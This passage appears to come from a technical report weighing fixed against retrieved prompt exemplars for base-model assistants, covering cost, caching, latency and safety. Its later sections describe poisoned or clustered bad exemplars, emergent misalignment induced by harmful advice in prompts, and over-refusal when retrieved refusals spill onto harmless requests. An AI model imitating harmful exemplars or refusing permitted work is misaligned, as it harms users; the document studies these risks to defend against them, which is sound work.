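The cost of a prompt can be measured in token-equivalents, where 1 is the price of one ordinary input token:

$$C = rF + U + eQ + s$$

$F$ is the number of cached tokens, and $r$ is the price of a cached token relative to an ordinary input token. $U$ is the number of tokens at full price, including the query and any retrieved exemplars. Embedding the query costs $eQ$, where $Q$ is the query's length in tokens and $e$ is the relative price of embedding a token. Searching the index costs $s$. A fixed set needs no embedding or search.

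If a query is 100 tokens long and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, URIAL's cached 1,011-token prompt and the query together cost as much as 0.1 × 1,011 + 100, or about 201, full-price tokens. Han's budget of 3,000 retrieved tokens, which are not cached, brings the cost to 3,000 + 100 = 3,100 full-price tokens, plus the cost of embedding and search.

Embedding the query and searching the pool take little computation. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a small embedding model at $0.02 per million tokens, a hundredth of the $2 input price of some of its language models, so embedding a query of about 100 tokens adds about 1 token-equivalent. Comparing a 768-component embedding with all 800,000 instructions in Lin and colleagues' pool takes about 0.6 billion multiplications, and a 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly ten times as many to process one token. A hosted search service can cost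 far more than the computation. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls to its file search tool, which is 1,250 token-equivalents per query at the same $2 price.

The price of cached tokens varies a lot. The table applies the formula to prices from OpenAI's page, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Cached price ÷ full price | Example models | Fixed prompt (token-equivalents) | Retrieved ÷ fixed |
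|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount listed) | davinci-002 | 1,111 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | GPT-4o | 606 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | GPT-4.1 | 353 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | GPT-6 Astra, most Claude models | 201 | 15.4 |
| 0.05 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 151 | 20.6 |
| 0.025 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 | 24.7 |

A ratio of 0.1 is therefore realistic, and the newest models are cheaper still. But davinci-002, the only base model in the table, has no cached price. A developer who runs an open base model on their own hardware can use prefix caching, but it saves machine time rather than reducing a listed price.

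The caching discount also makes long fixed sets cheap. When cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a fixed set of 30,000 tokens costs the same per query as 3,000 retrieved tokens. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* notes that researchers working with hundreds of exemplars tend to reuse one random set for every query, partly because caching makes this much cheaper.

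Caching saves money only if queries arrive before the stored prefix expires and the prefix is long enough to store. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prefix for five minutes, or twice the price for an hour. If each query arrives after the prefix expires, each one incurs the storage price, and URIAL's prompt costs about 1,364 token-equivalents instead of 201. OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models, so URIAL's 1,011 would fall just short, though the exact count depends on how each model splits text into tokens. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* lists a minimum of 512 tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which even the one-exemplar version of URIAL would meet.

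The total cost also includes output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on most current models. URIAL's answers on Llama 2 7B averaged 200 words, or about 300 tokens, which would cost the same as 1,500 input tokens. Adding that to each prompt's cost gives 1,701 for the fixed prompt and 4,600 for the retrieved one, so retrieval costs 2.7 times as much overall, compared with 15 times for the prompt alone.

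### Waiting time and memory

Time to first token is how long a user waits before the answer begins. Retrieval lengthens it because the program has to embed the query and search the pool before the model can start, and the model then has to process the exemplars.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, measured the second delay on classification tasks, where the answers were short labels and most of the time went to processing the prompt. On a single GPU, Llama 3.1 8B handled 1.3 queries per second (about 0.77 seconds each) with about 9,000 tokens of freshly retrieved exemplars, and 11.6 per second (about 0.09 seconds each) with 30,000 cached tokens. If time scales with length, 3,000 retrieved tokens would take about a quarter of a second on the same hardware. A much more expensive prompt can therefore add only a fraction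 of a second of waiting.

A developer can also prepare a fixed set in advance. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends sending a request that produces no output, so that the prefix is already stored when the first user arrives. This doesn't work for retrieved exemplars, because the program can't choose them until it has the query.

Developers who run their own model also need more memory for retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B uses 0.125 MiB to store the keys and values for one token, so URIAL's prompt takes about 126 MiB. If the server handles 32 queries at once, they can share one copy. With retrieval, each query needs its own 375 MiB, or nearly 12 GiB for all 32.

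### Building and maintaining the pool

A developer pays most of the cost of the pool before the first query. At $0.02 per million tokens, embedding a pool of 800,000 instructions of 50 tokens each would cost less than a dollar.

Good responses cost much more. At 300 tokens per response and $10 per million output tokens, the current price of both GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, having a model write all the responses in Han's pool would cost about $29. A fair test of retrieval against URIAL would require rewriting all 800,000 responses in Lin and colleagues' pool, which would cost about $2,400 for the output alone. Batch processing would halve these costs.

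Checking the responses takes the most work. A person can read URIAL's three exemplars in a few minutes, but reading a pool of 800,000 at one minute each would take more than six working years. A developer who switches encoders also has to embed the whole pool again, because vectors from different encoders aren't comparable.

Fixed sets also take upfront work if a developer finds them by greedy search, which needs thousands of judged answers. Writing three exemplars by hand avoids this search.

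### A fixed core with a few retrieved exemplars

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to retrieve fewer exemplars and put them after a fixed set, so the server can reuse its cached computation for most of the prompt. Golchin and colleagues tested this with prompts of 50 to 200 exemplars. Each prompt contained the 20 exemplars nearest to the query, and the rest were a cached set chosen either at random or by clustering.

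To build the clustered core, they grouped the embeddings of the test queries, found the centre of each group, and took the exemplars closest to each centre. This method needs a sample of queries in advance, although a developer can update the core as queries come in.

Golchin and colleagues could not directly measure how much compute Google's Gemini models use, so they estimated it from the number of token pairs that attention compares. Processing $n$ new tokens takes about $n^2$ comparisons. If $c$ tokens are cached and $s$ are new, it takes about $cs + s^2$. If all exemplars are the same length, we can count in exemplars instead of tokens. A 200-exemplar prompt with 180 cached then takes 180 × 20 + 20² = 4,000 units, compared with 200² = 40,000 without caching, which matches the tenfold reduction they report. For 50 exemplars, they report a reduction of nearly half.

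The saving in money would be smaller, because services charge by the token. If cached tokens were a tenth of the normal price, the 200-exemplar prompt would cost 180 × 0.1 + 20 = 38 units instead of 200, or about a fifth of the uncached price.

The method lost little or no accuracy. On four datasets covering inference between sentences, question sorting, maths and tool choice, both versions matched similarity retrieval where it did best, and beat it on two. On the tool-choice dataset, similar exemplars were no better than none, random exemplars helped, and the mixture did better than random exemplars alone.

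None of these tests used open-ended instructions or base models. For a base model, the natural version would be URIAL followed by two retrieved exemplars. If each exemplar had 280 tokens, the average for Han's random exemplars, the prompt would use 101 + 560 + 100 = 761 token-equivalents, a quarter of the full retrieved prompt. Every prompt would also include URIAL's refusal. The retrieved exemplars would come last, where they may influence the answer's style most, so it is unclear whether the combination would keep URIAL's scores.

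### Storing blocks of exemplars

Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention (DBSA), a method from Xiao and colleagues, lets a server reuse stored computation even when the exemplars change. It uses the block pattern that Bertsch and colleagues tried on Banking-77, so the stored vectors no longer depend on all the preceding text.

1. Process the pool in blocks of 50 exemplars, each attending only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first. Store the keys and values.
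2. For each query, use BM25 to choose the most relevant blocks, up to 30% of the pool. Always include the first block.
3. Join the stored keys and values of the chosen blocks, adjust them for their new positions, and let the query attend to all of them.

The table compares the time per query with that of ordinary retrieval, which has no cache. The cached fixed set includes the whole pool, which is either 30,000 or 90,000 tokens.

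| Method | Llama 2 7B, 30,000 | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 | Llama 3.1 8B, 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no cache | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cached fixed set | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| DBSA | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| Fine-tuned model, no exemplars | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.046 |

DBSA was 10 to 19 times faster than ordinary retrieval on Llama 3.1, but only slightly faster than the cached fixed set. Llama 3.1 shares keys and values between attention heads, which makes attending to a long cached prompt much faster than on Llama 2. On newer models, a developer whose exemplar pool fits in the context window gets most of the speedup from plain prefix caching. DBSA is more useful when the pool is too large for the window or changes often, since adding exemplars means processing only the new blocks.

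DBSA was slightly less accurate than ordinary retrieval. Averaged over the five classification datasets, it scored 82.4% against 84.8% on Llama 2. On Llama 3.1 with the larger pool, it scored 90.0% against 91.0%.

Attention between blocks was essential. When the query could attend to the whole pool, Llama 2 scored 84% with ordinary attention and 82% with DBSA's pattern. It scored 27% when blocks couldn't attend to the two before them, and 9% when each block was processed alone. So, at least on this model, a developer can't simply store exemplars separately and paste them together. Reversing the order of the stored blocks lowered the average score from 83.4% to 79.4%, but sorting them by relevance made no difference.

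Xiao and colleagues tested only classification, and their block size would not suit instruction pools. A block of fifty of Han's exemplars would average about 14,000 tokens, nearly five times Han's token budget. Smaller blocks might work, but the key-value cache for the full pool of about 2.7 million tokens would still take up around 330 GiB on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Varying the number of exemplars

Another way to save is to give easy queries fewer exemplars. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, add exemplars a few at a time, starting with the most relevant, and ask the model after each group whether it is confident enough to answer. From the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", they calculate the entropy

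$$H = -\sum_{c \in \{\text{Yes},\,\text{No}\}} p(c)\log p(c)$$

which is high when the two are about equally likely. The program stops adding exemplars when $H$ falls below a threshold. In one reading-comprehension example, the threshold was 0.65 and the entropy stayed above it for 4 to 24 exemplars. It fell to 0.62 with 28, so the program used 28.

Entropy is also low when the model assigns a probability near 1 to "No", so this rule could stop the program even though the model predicts that it isn't ready. The example threshold is also loose, since a split of about 65% to 35% passes.

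AdapShot stores each exemplar's keys and values separately and reuses them by rotating the keys to fit their new positions. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it ran 4.64 times as fast as DBSA on average over seven tasks, and scored higher on all of them. Reuse saved only 2.5% of the running time on a commonsense task and 10.7% on school maths, so most of the speedup probably comes from using fewer exemplars.

The accuracy results are less consistent on a smaller model. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% with AdapShot, 61.9% with DBSA and 57.9% with a fixed 512 exemplars. AdapShot's results with separately stored exemplars are also hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' 9% for isolated blocks. The two papers used different models and tasks, which may explain the discrepancy, but a developer should test the approach on their own model first.

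All seven tasks have answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about open-ended instructions. The confidence question may not work for those instructions, because a base model can write some kind of answer to almost any request, and being confident doesn't mean it will use the right tone or format.

### Dropping the exemplars partway through

The method in *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, called PICA, is the exception. Its developers tested it on open-ended instructions with base models. PICA drops the exemplars after ten tokens of the answer, as in the experiment described earlier, but keeps a trace of them:

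1. While the model writes those ten tokens, the program saves the model's internal values, from the early layers, at the marker tokens between the query and the answer.
2. The program removes the exemplars and has the model continue from the query and the ten tokens, with the saved values copied in at the markers.

The saved values gave higher quality than ordinary prompting. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against text-davinci-003 rose by 3.4 points on Llama 2 7B, 3.0 on Llama 2 13B and 4.4 on Mistral 7B. Scores on just-eval-instruct mostly rose too, though depth fell by 0.21 on Llama 2 13B. PICA often did poorly on requests for lists, probably because the model needs guidance at the start of every item, not just at the start of the answer. This could be a problem with URIAL's exemplars, which teach the model to answer in numbered lists.

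PICA ran 4.8 to 5.5 times as fast as ordinary prompting, nearly as fast as prompting with no exemplars. But the researchers forced every answer to 4,096 tokens and used no other techniques to speed up generation. The saving would be smaller for a typical answer of 300 tokens, and smaller still compared with a fixed prompt that the server has already cached.

PICA also doesn't shorten the main delay that retrieval adds, the wait for the first word, because the model still has to process all 3,000 retrieved tokens before writing it. It saves computation only on later tokens, which no longer attend to the exemplars. To use PICA, a developer needs access to the model's internal values, which commercial services don't normally provide.

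## Can retrieved exemplars bring in unwanted behaviour?

Retrieved exemplars can bring in unwanted behaviour, most likely on risky requests, where it matters most. A base model has not been trained in what an assistant should refuse, so it relies on its exemplars for that. A retriever picks exemplars whose instructions resemble the query, without considering the responses, so a risky request tends to retrieve other risky requests and whatever answers the pool holds for them. If those answers are good, retrieval can make the model safer. Much of the evidence comes from post-trained models, and most of the evidence on base models dates from 2023.

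### Why the average quality of the pool is misleading

A developer might accept a pool in which 0.5% of the exemplars are bad, meaning that the response is one the assistant should never give. Suppose each prompt contains nine exemplars, about as many as Han used. If a share $p$ of the exemplars is bad and each pick is independent of the others, the chance that a prompt contains at least one bad exemplar is

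$$1 - (1 - p)^9.$$

For $p = 0.005$, the chance of drawing at least one bad exemplar is about 4% if the program draws at random from the whole pool. A retriever instead draws from the query's neighbourhood, the exemplars whose instructions are closest to it. Bad exemplars probably aren't spread evenly across the pool, and few are likely to be answers to questions about mortgages, for example. If 5% of the neighbourhood is bad, the chance rises to about 37%.

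Han's pool had 9,716 exemplars, so 0.5% of it would be about 49. The table shows what happens if 49 hypothetical bad exemplars are all in one part of the pool and the query falls in that part.

| Part of the pool containing the 49 bad exemplars | Bad share of that part | Chance of at least one bad exemplar in nine | Average number in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,716 | 0.5% | 4% | 0.05 |
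| 972 | 5% | 37% | 0.45 |
| 243 | 20% | 87% | 1.8 |
| 97 | 50% | more than 99% | 4.5 |

Similar requests lie close together, so retrieval may give one query four bad exemplars and another none. Compared with independent picks at the same average share of bad exemplars, this affects fewer prompts but puts more bad exemplars, on average, in each affected prompt.

An ordinary benchmark would probably miss the problem. If 1% of 300 test queries are risky, that is three queries, and if each has a 37% chance of getting a bad exemplar, only about one of the 300 would get one.

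Bad exemplars also do more damage when they are close to the query. Lyu and colleagues found that in classification, a wrong label matters much more on a near neighbour than on a random exemplar. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in agents that retrieve records of their own past tasks as exemplars. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. This held for a driving agent, one that answers questions about health records, and one that detects network attacks.

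Someone with access to the pool could also cause unwanted behaviour deliberately. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval made classification less vulnerable to altered queries but more vulnerable to altered exemplars.

A fixed set avoids most of this risk because a developer can read every exemplar before using it. However, retrieved exemplars can contain less unwanted behaviour than the rest of the pool. If a cautious model wrote all the responses, the exemplars closest to a risky request may be mostly refusals.

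### Han's "roast me" prompt

Han's pool was partly like this, since GPT-3.5 wrote all of its responses. One test prompt asked the model to roast the user brutally, with swearing. Meta had used the same prompt to illustrate safety when describing how it trained Llama 2's chat version. Han lists the five prompts in the pool nearest to this one.

| Rank | Retrieved prompt, in brief | GPT-3.5's response |
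|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell a dirty joke | refused |
| 2 | List the materials and steps for cursing a person | refused |
| 3 | Pretend to be a cat and reply only by meowing | answered |
| 4 | Help invent a character with superpowers | answered |
| 5 | Act as a Linux terminal | answered |

Han generated four answers with each of two Llama 2 base models (13 billion and 70 billion parameters) and printed one success and one failure for each. Both models sometimes declined politely and sometimes insulted the user. The 70-billion-parameter model's insults were much cruder. Han doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

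Han suspects that mixing refusals with ordinary answers caused the inconsistency. This is plausible because, when the exemplars make both an apology and an insult likely openings, random sampling picks one and the base model continues from it. The two refusals were in the best positions, directly before the query, but the model still didn't refuse every time.

The retrieved prompts aren't very close to the request. The second seems to be about casting a spell. The other three contain "I want you to", which appears twice in the query, so the encoder may have matched the wording more than the subject. None of the retrieved prompts is a request for insults, so it was unclear whether the refusals applied.

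Han suggests a larger pool with finer distinctions between requests. That would bring in closer matches, but these help only if their responses are the ones the developer wants. The user in this prompt asked for the insults, so a developer building a comedy app might consider the polite refusal to be the failure. Preferences about such answers can also vary by group, which SPICA is designed to account for.

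### Imported refusals, errors and tone

A retriever can bring in a refusal as easily as a harmful answer. If someone asks Han's system for a slightly rude limerick for a wedding, it might retrieve the exemplar in which GPT-3.5 refused to tell a dirty joke, and the model might then refuse to write the limerick.

Harmless requests that sound risky are the most likely to be wrongly refused, because an encoder can place them near requests that really are risky. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures the over-refusal rate of post-trained models, which is the share of safe prompts that a model fully or partly refuses. It reports that many safety defences do worst on harmless prompts with sensitive wording. Its results don't come from retrieved exemplars, but an exemplar pool with many refusals could plausibly have the same effect.

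Factual errors are easier to measure. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 2 7B. The test question asks for the smallest structural and functional units of living organisms, and the exemplar asks for the smallest unit of an organ. The model correctly answered "Cells" when the exemplar's answer was "Cells", but it answered "tissues" when the exemplar's answer was changed to "tissues", and "Earth" when it was changed to "Earth".

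They then corrupted part of the exemplar pool for several tasks. Some of the wrong answers were plausible ones written by GPT-4, and others were unrelated answers taken from another task. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how many percentage points similarity retrieval gained over random exemplars. The model was the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

| Task | All answers correct | 20% plausible errors | 60% plausible errors | 60% unrelated answers |
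|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Web Questions | 9.8 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| GeoQuery | 16.2 | 14.8 | 8.7 | −4.1 |
| NL2Bash | 7.8 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

When one in five answers in the exemplar pool was wrong, retrieval kept most of its advantage over random exemplars. When three in five were wrong, it kept about half or less, and on GeoQuery it did worse than random exemplars if the wrong answers were unrelated to the questions. The wrong answers also lowered scores for both methods. OPT-6.7B, a base model, averaged 23.5% with a clean pool, 20.2% when 20% of the answers were plausible errors, and 15.0% when 60% were.

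Gao and colleagues spread the errors evenly through the pool, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when errors cluster, as they probably do in a real pool. An author who misunderstands tax law is likely to get many tax questions wrong, and a tax query would then retrieve several of those wrong answers.

Retrieved exemplars bring in tone in the same way. If the nearest exemplars are sarcastic forum replies, a base model is likely to be sarcastic too, even if the rest of the pool is polite. The risk is highest with pools assembled from many datasets.

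### Harmful answers as exemplars and as documents

Exemplars that show bad behaviour in one narrow area may also make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it after fine-tuning, but examples in the prompt can also cause it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the way a prompt presents harmful text matters. They showed a model the same eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in two ways. In one version, each piece was the response in an exemplar, and the prompt ended with a space for the model's own response. In the other, the pieces were excerpts from documents for the model to consult, without the users' questions. The model then answered one of 64 questions, many unrelated to money or sport. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice for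 each subject.

Another model scored every answer for alignment and coherence. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

| Model | Advice | As exemplars | As documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | financial | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | sports | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | financial | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | financial | 1.6 | 0.8 |
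| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | financial | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Gemini, the gaps were 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports. They barely shrank when the researchers kept only the 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, medicine or crime. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Given the exemplars, Gemini recommended cutting off all friends and family back home, but given the same advice in documents, it suggested learning some phrases and getting to know people gradually.

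The last row of the table is a weaker result than the others because the researchers collected only 32 answers per condition from each of those models. They also found no consistent gap in a range of open-weight models, all of them instruction-tuned.

In further tests, Gemini gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained both harmful content and a cue to continue it. When the documents came with an instruction to continue the style of the text, misaligned answers to the financial version rose from 0% to 68%. The rate was 0% when the prompt kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the pairs as negative examples, and also when safe advice of the same length came with the same instruction to continue.

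An exemplar prompt for a base model always contains that cue, because the prompt ends at a marker where another response belongs. A base model also lacks the refusal training that may have protected GPT-5.5 and Claude. Base models would therefore probably imitate harmful exemplars readily, but this is an inference, since every model in the study was post-trained. It is harder to predict whether the behaviour would spread to unrelated questions, because that may depend on something post-training teaches, such as treating the assistant as a single character with consistent values.

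### The retrieval test

A retrieval experiment in the same study complicates the neighbourhood argument. The researchers built a collection of harmful and safe documents in equal numbers, matched by query and length, and had Gemini answer questions on the relevant topic using the eight documents the retriever ranked highest. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved for finance and 46% for sports, so the retriever didn't favour them.

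This doesn't refute the argument, because every harmful document in the collection had a safe counterpart on the same query, so no part of the collection could be much worse than any other. A pool gathered from real conversations isn't balanced in this way, and nobody seems to have measured how bad answers cluster in such a pool.

Even so, the retrieved documents had a large effect when the prompt told the model to follow their behaviour.

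| Topic | Harmful share of retrieved documents | Unsafe answers, documents as evidence | Unsafe answers, documents as behaviour to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 26% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Sports | 46% | 2.6% | 54.5% |

In finance, about two harmful documents out of eight were enough to make nearly one in five answers unsafe. The effect was weaker on the 64 unrelated general questions, where the finance documents produced misaligned answers in 4.5% of coherent responses. None were misaligned when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, but the difference was not significant after correction.

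In separate tests where the user's message told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, Liu and colleagues reduced the rate to zero by adding a system message that described the text as untrusted evidence. Developers can't count on this with a base model, because it hasn't been trained to give system messages priority over other text.

Adding good exemplars may not cancel out the bad ones. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that harmful exemplars had the most influence when they came just before the query, and that harmless ones offset them in only some of the post-trained models tested.

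### Retrieving safe responses

The same mechanism helps the developer if the pool has good answers to risky messages. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) used ProsocialDialog as its pool, a set of about 42,000 conversations in which one person says something offensive or harmful and the other responds constructively. For each new message, the program retrieved up to ten of these conversations and put them in the prompt of a base model from Meta's OPT family.

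As the number of exemplars grew, a classifier rated more replies as safe, both on held-out conversations from ProsocialDialog and on DiaSafety, a separate collection of messages designed to provoke unsafe replies. With no exemplars, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model gave safe replies to 62.9% of the ProsocialDialog messages and 57.8% of the DiaSafety messages. With ten retrieved exemplars, the DiaSafety figure rose to 77.6%.

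Similar exemplars clearly beat random ones on ProsocialDialog, whose test messages resemble the exemplar pool. The advantage was less clear on DiaSafety, where BM25 did about as well as random choice in the main results, though in an appendix BM25 and both embedding retrievers beat random choice on both datasets. Random exemplars also reduced toxicity substantially, so a large part of the benefit came from having any safe exemplars.

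The table compares retrieval with methods that change the model or its decoding, using the 6.7-billion-parameter model on DiaSafety. Each method's win rate is the average share of comparisons it won when GPT-3.5 judged pairs of replies for helpfulness, relevance, detail and respect.

| Method | Safe replies (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT with no exemplars | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| Ten retrieved exemplars | 77.6 | 69.1 |
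| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2 | 41.9 |
| Self-Debias (lowers the probability of words the model itself associates with toxicity) | 67.2 | 51.8 |
| Director (a trained classifier guides each word) | 79.8 | 43.0 |

Without any training, retrieval was nearly as safe as the best method, and its replies were by far the most useful. Fine-tuned and classifier-guided models tended to give safe but dull replies, such as telling users their opinion was wrong.

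Human raters agreed that the exemplars made replies more constructive. They compared replies from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with and without ten retrieved exemplars, on 150 messages from each dataset. On ProsocialDialog, they found the replies with exemplars more constructive in 71.1% of comparisons and the plain replies in 8.7%, with the rest ties. On DiaSafety, the figures were 56.7% and 14.4%. Raters also found the replies with exemplars more engaging on DiaSafety, by 54.2% to 26.7%, but found the plain replies more engaging on ProsocialDialog, by 45.8% to 35.3%.

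The study covers only toxicity in conversations of one or two exchanges. Most of the messages are offensive remarks, and pushing back on these is a different skill from refusing a request for dangerous instructions. Its exemplar pool was also made for the purpose, whereas a general instruction pool contains few responses that push back or refuse. This may be why Lin and colleagues' retrieved exemplars scored 2.17 out of 5 for safety, against 4.29 for their fixed set.

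### Screening the pool by neighbourhood

A developer who checks a random sample of the pool will mostly read harmless exemplars. If 0.5% of the pool is bad, a sample of 200 contains one bad exemplar on average. If 5% of the neighbourhood around risky requests is bad, 200 exemplars from there contain about ten. It is more efficient to work backwards from the queries:

1. Write or collect a list of risky queries, and add harmless ones that sound risky.
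2. Run the retriever on each, with the same encoder and settings as in normal use.
3. Read the responses that come up, or have a judge model flag suspicious ones for a person to read.
4. Rewrite the bad responses, and repeat until the retrieved sets look right.

Rewriting a harmful answer in the exemplar pool is better than deleting it. If the developer deletes it, the retriever moves on to the next-nearest exemplar, which may be an ordinary request that the assistant fulfilled. A prompt with only such exemplars gives the model no refusals to imitate. Meade and colleagues' results suggest that it is worth including good responses to risky messages in the pool so that the retriever can find them.

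No study seems to have tested this procedure on a base model with open-ended instructions. The closest evidence comes from methods for removing errors. Gao and colleagues' method, Local Perplexity Ranking, checks each retrieved exemplar against its four nearest neighbours in the pool. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$\text{Perplexity}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})\right)$$

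where $z$ is the instruction and response together, and $n$ is its number of tokens. Wrong answers tend to have higher perplexity, but so do hard questions. Comparing an exemplar only with its neighbours, which are probably about as difficult, helps to separate the two. If its perplexity falls in the upper part of the group, the program swaps it for the nearest neighbour that passes the same test.

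On SciQ, a science reading test, similarity retrieval scored 68.6% with a clean pool and 29.3% when 60% of the answers in the pool were unrelated to their questions. The swaps raised the second score to 48.1%. With a clean pool, they sometimes lowered scores slightly, for example from 35.7% to 33.9% on NL2Bash.

The method assumes that most neighbours are correct. With similarity retrieval, it added an average of 10 points over four tasks when 60% of the pool had unrelated answers, but only about 1 point when 90% did. This is a serious weakness for harmful content, which tends to cluster. A fluent, harmful answer to a harmful question may have low perplexity under a base model. In a neighbourhood where most risky requests got willing answers, the rare refusal could have the highest perplexity, and the method might replace it. Perplexity can help find mismatched answers, but a person or a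 judge model has to check for harm.

Not every unwanted exemplar needs removing, because a retriever rarely selects exemplars that are far from every query. When Yu and colleagues replaced half of a classification pool with examples from unrelated tasks, accuracy fell by only about 5% of its original level. It is more useful to clean the exemplars that retrievers do select.

Screening matters even more when a developer adds the model's own answers to the pool. Xiong and colleagues tested this on their three agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. Each started with a small pool of verified records and then handled a long series of tasks. The strict check, which stood in for a careful human reviewer, compared each result with the known correct answer.

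| What goes into the pool | Health records, accuracy (%) | Driving, success (%) | Network attacks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed pool of verified records) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that pass the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding every record to the pool was worse than adding none. The health records agent's screened pool was also smaller, with 1,012 records against 2,411 in the unscreened one. Adding only the records a language model approved helped a lot on health records but did worse than the fixed pool on driving, so automatic screening isn't always good enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a further risk for agents that summarise their past work into general lessons. A mistaken lesson affects new tasks, and the agent may then repeat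 the mistake in its next set of lessons.

These agents work on tasks with checkable results. To assess open-ended answers, a developer would need a person or a judge model, and a judge's biases would enter the pool along with the answers.

### Fixed safety exemplars in every prompt

A developer can also put the same one or two refusals in every prompt and retrieve the other exemplars. This covers queries that no one anticipated when screening the pool, and it guarantees that every prompt has at least one or two good exemplars, which retrieval alone can't do.

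Meade and colleagues' results provide some support. They randomly cut their pool from about 42,000 conversations to 4,230 and then to 10, and even the pool of 10 reduced toxicity substantially. Each prompt used ten exemplars, so that pool was effectively a fixed set. Safe responses also seem to transfer between situations, since a calm objection fits many offensive remarks. When the researchers shuffled the safe responses among the retrieved conversations, the replies stayed just as safe. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that mismatched responses do real damage with ordinary instructions, where the answer to one question rarely fits another.

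Hua and colleagues' plain fixed set included a refusal but had a low safety score, which is less reassuring. A developer should therefore test any fixed refusal with retrieved exemplars around it.

The best position for the fixed refusals is uncertain. Putting them first allows prefix caching but leaves the retrieved exemplars, including any bad ones, closest to the query. Meade and colleagues found that order made little difference to toxicity in OPT models, while Dai and Patel found a strong effect of order in most of the post-trained models they tested. A developer could compare both positions on a few hundred risky queries.

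Fixed refusals may also make the model too cautious. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found that over-refusal varied with both the defence and the model, and that defences using examples in the prompt usually balanced safety and usefulness better than rule-based filters. Meade and colleagues found that safety exemplars did not worsen ordinary conversation. On a set of harmless dialogues, ten exemplars raised the share of safe replies from the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 83.2% to 89.9%, and word overlap with reference replies rose slightly for the 13-billion-parameter model. But none of their exemplars was a flat refusal. It would be sensible to pair each fixed refusal with a similar-sounding harmless request that gets a full answer, so that the prompt shows which requests to refuse and which to answer.

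### Logging what was retrieved

With a fixed set, a developer knows which exemplars preceded a bad answer. With retrieval, the exemplars vary with the query, and an encoder update or an edit to the pool can change which ones the same query retrieves. Unless the system records the exemplars, nobody can reconstruct the prompt later. A useful log entry contains the query, each exemplar's identifier and similarity score, their order, and the versions of the pool and encoder.

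Han argues that retrieval has an advantage over fine-tuning because developers can see the few exemplars behind each answer, whereas in fine-tuning thousands of examples jointly change the weights. A developer can inspect the retrieved prompts and find that the pool contains inappropriate material or has little on some topic. Han explained the "roast me" answers by inspecting prompts in this way.

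A developer who reads the exemplars can only suspect which one caused a bad answer. To test the suspicion, they can regenerate the answer several times with that exemplar and several times without it. One run of each isn't enough when the model samples at random, as Han's mixed results show. If bad answers are rarer without the exemplar, the developer can rewrite it and use the log to find other queries that retrieved it.

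Logs can also guide routine cleaning. Xiong and colleagues had their agents delete records that were rarely retrieved or had repeatedly led to poor results when used as exemplars. Combined with screening of new records, this improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over letting the pool grow unchecked. In a general instruction pool, though, deleting rarely used exemplars could remove a good refusal of a dangerous request that comes up only once a year.
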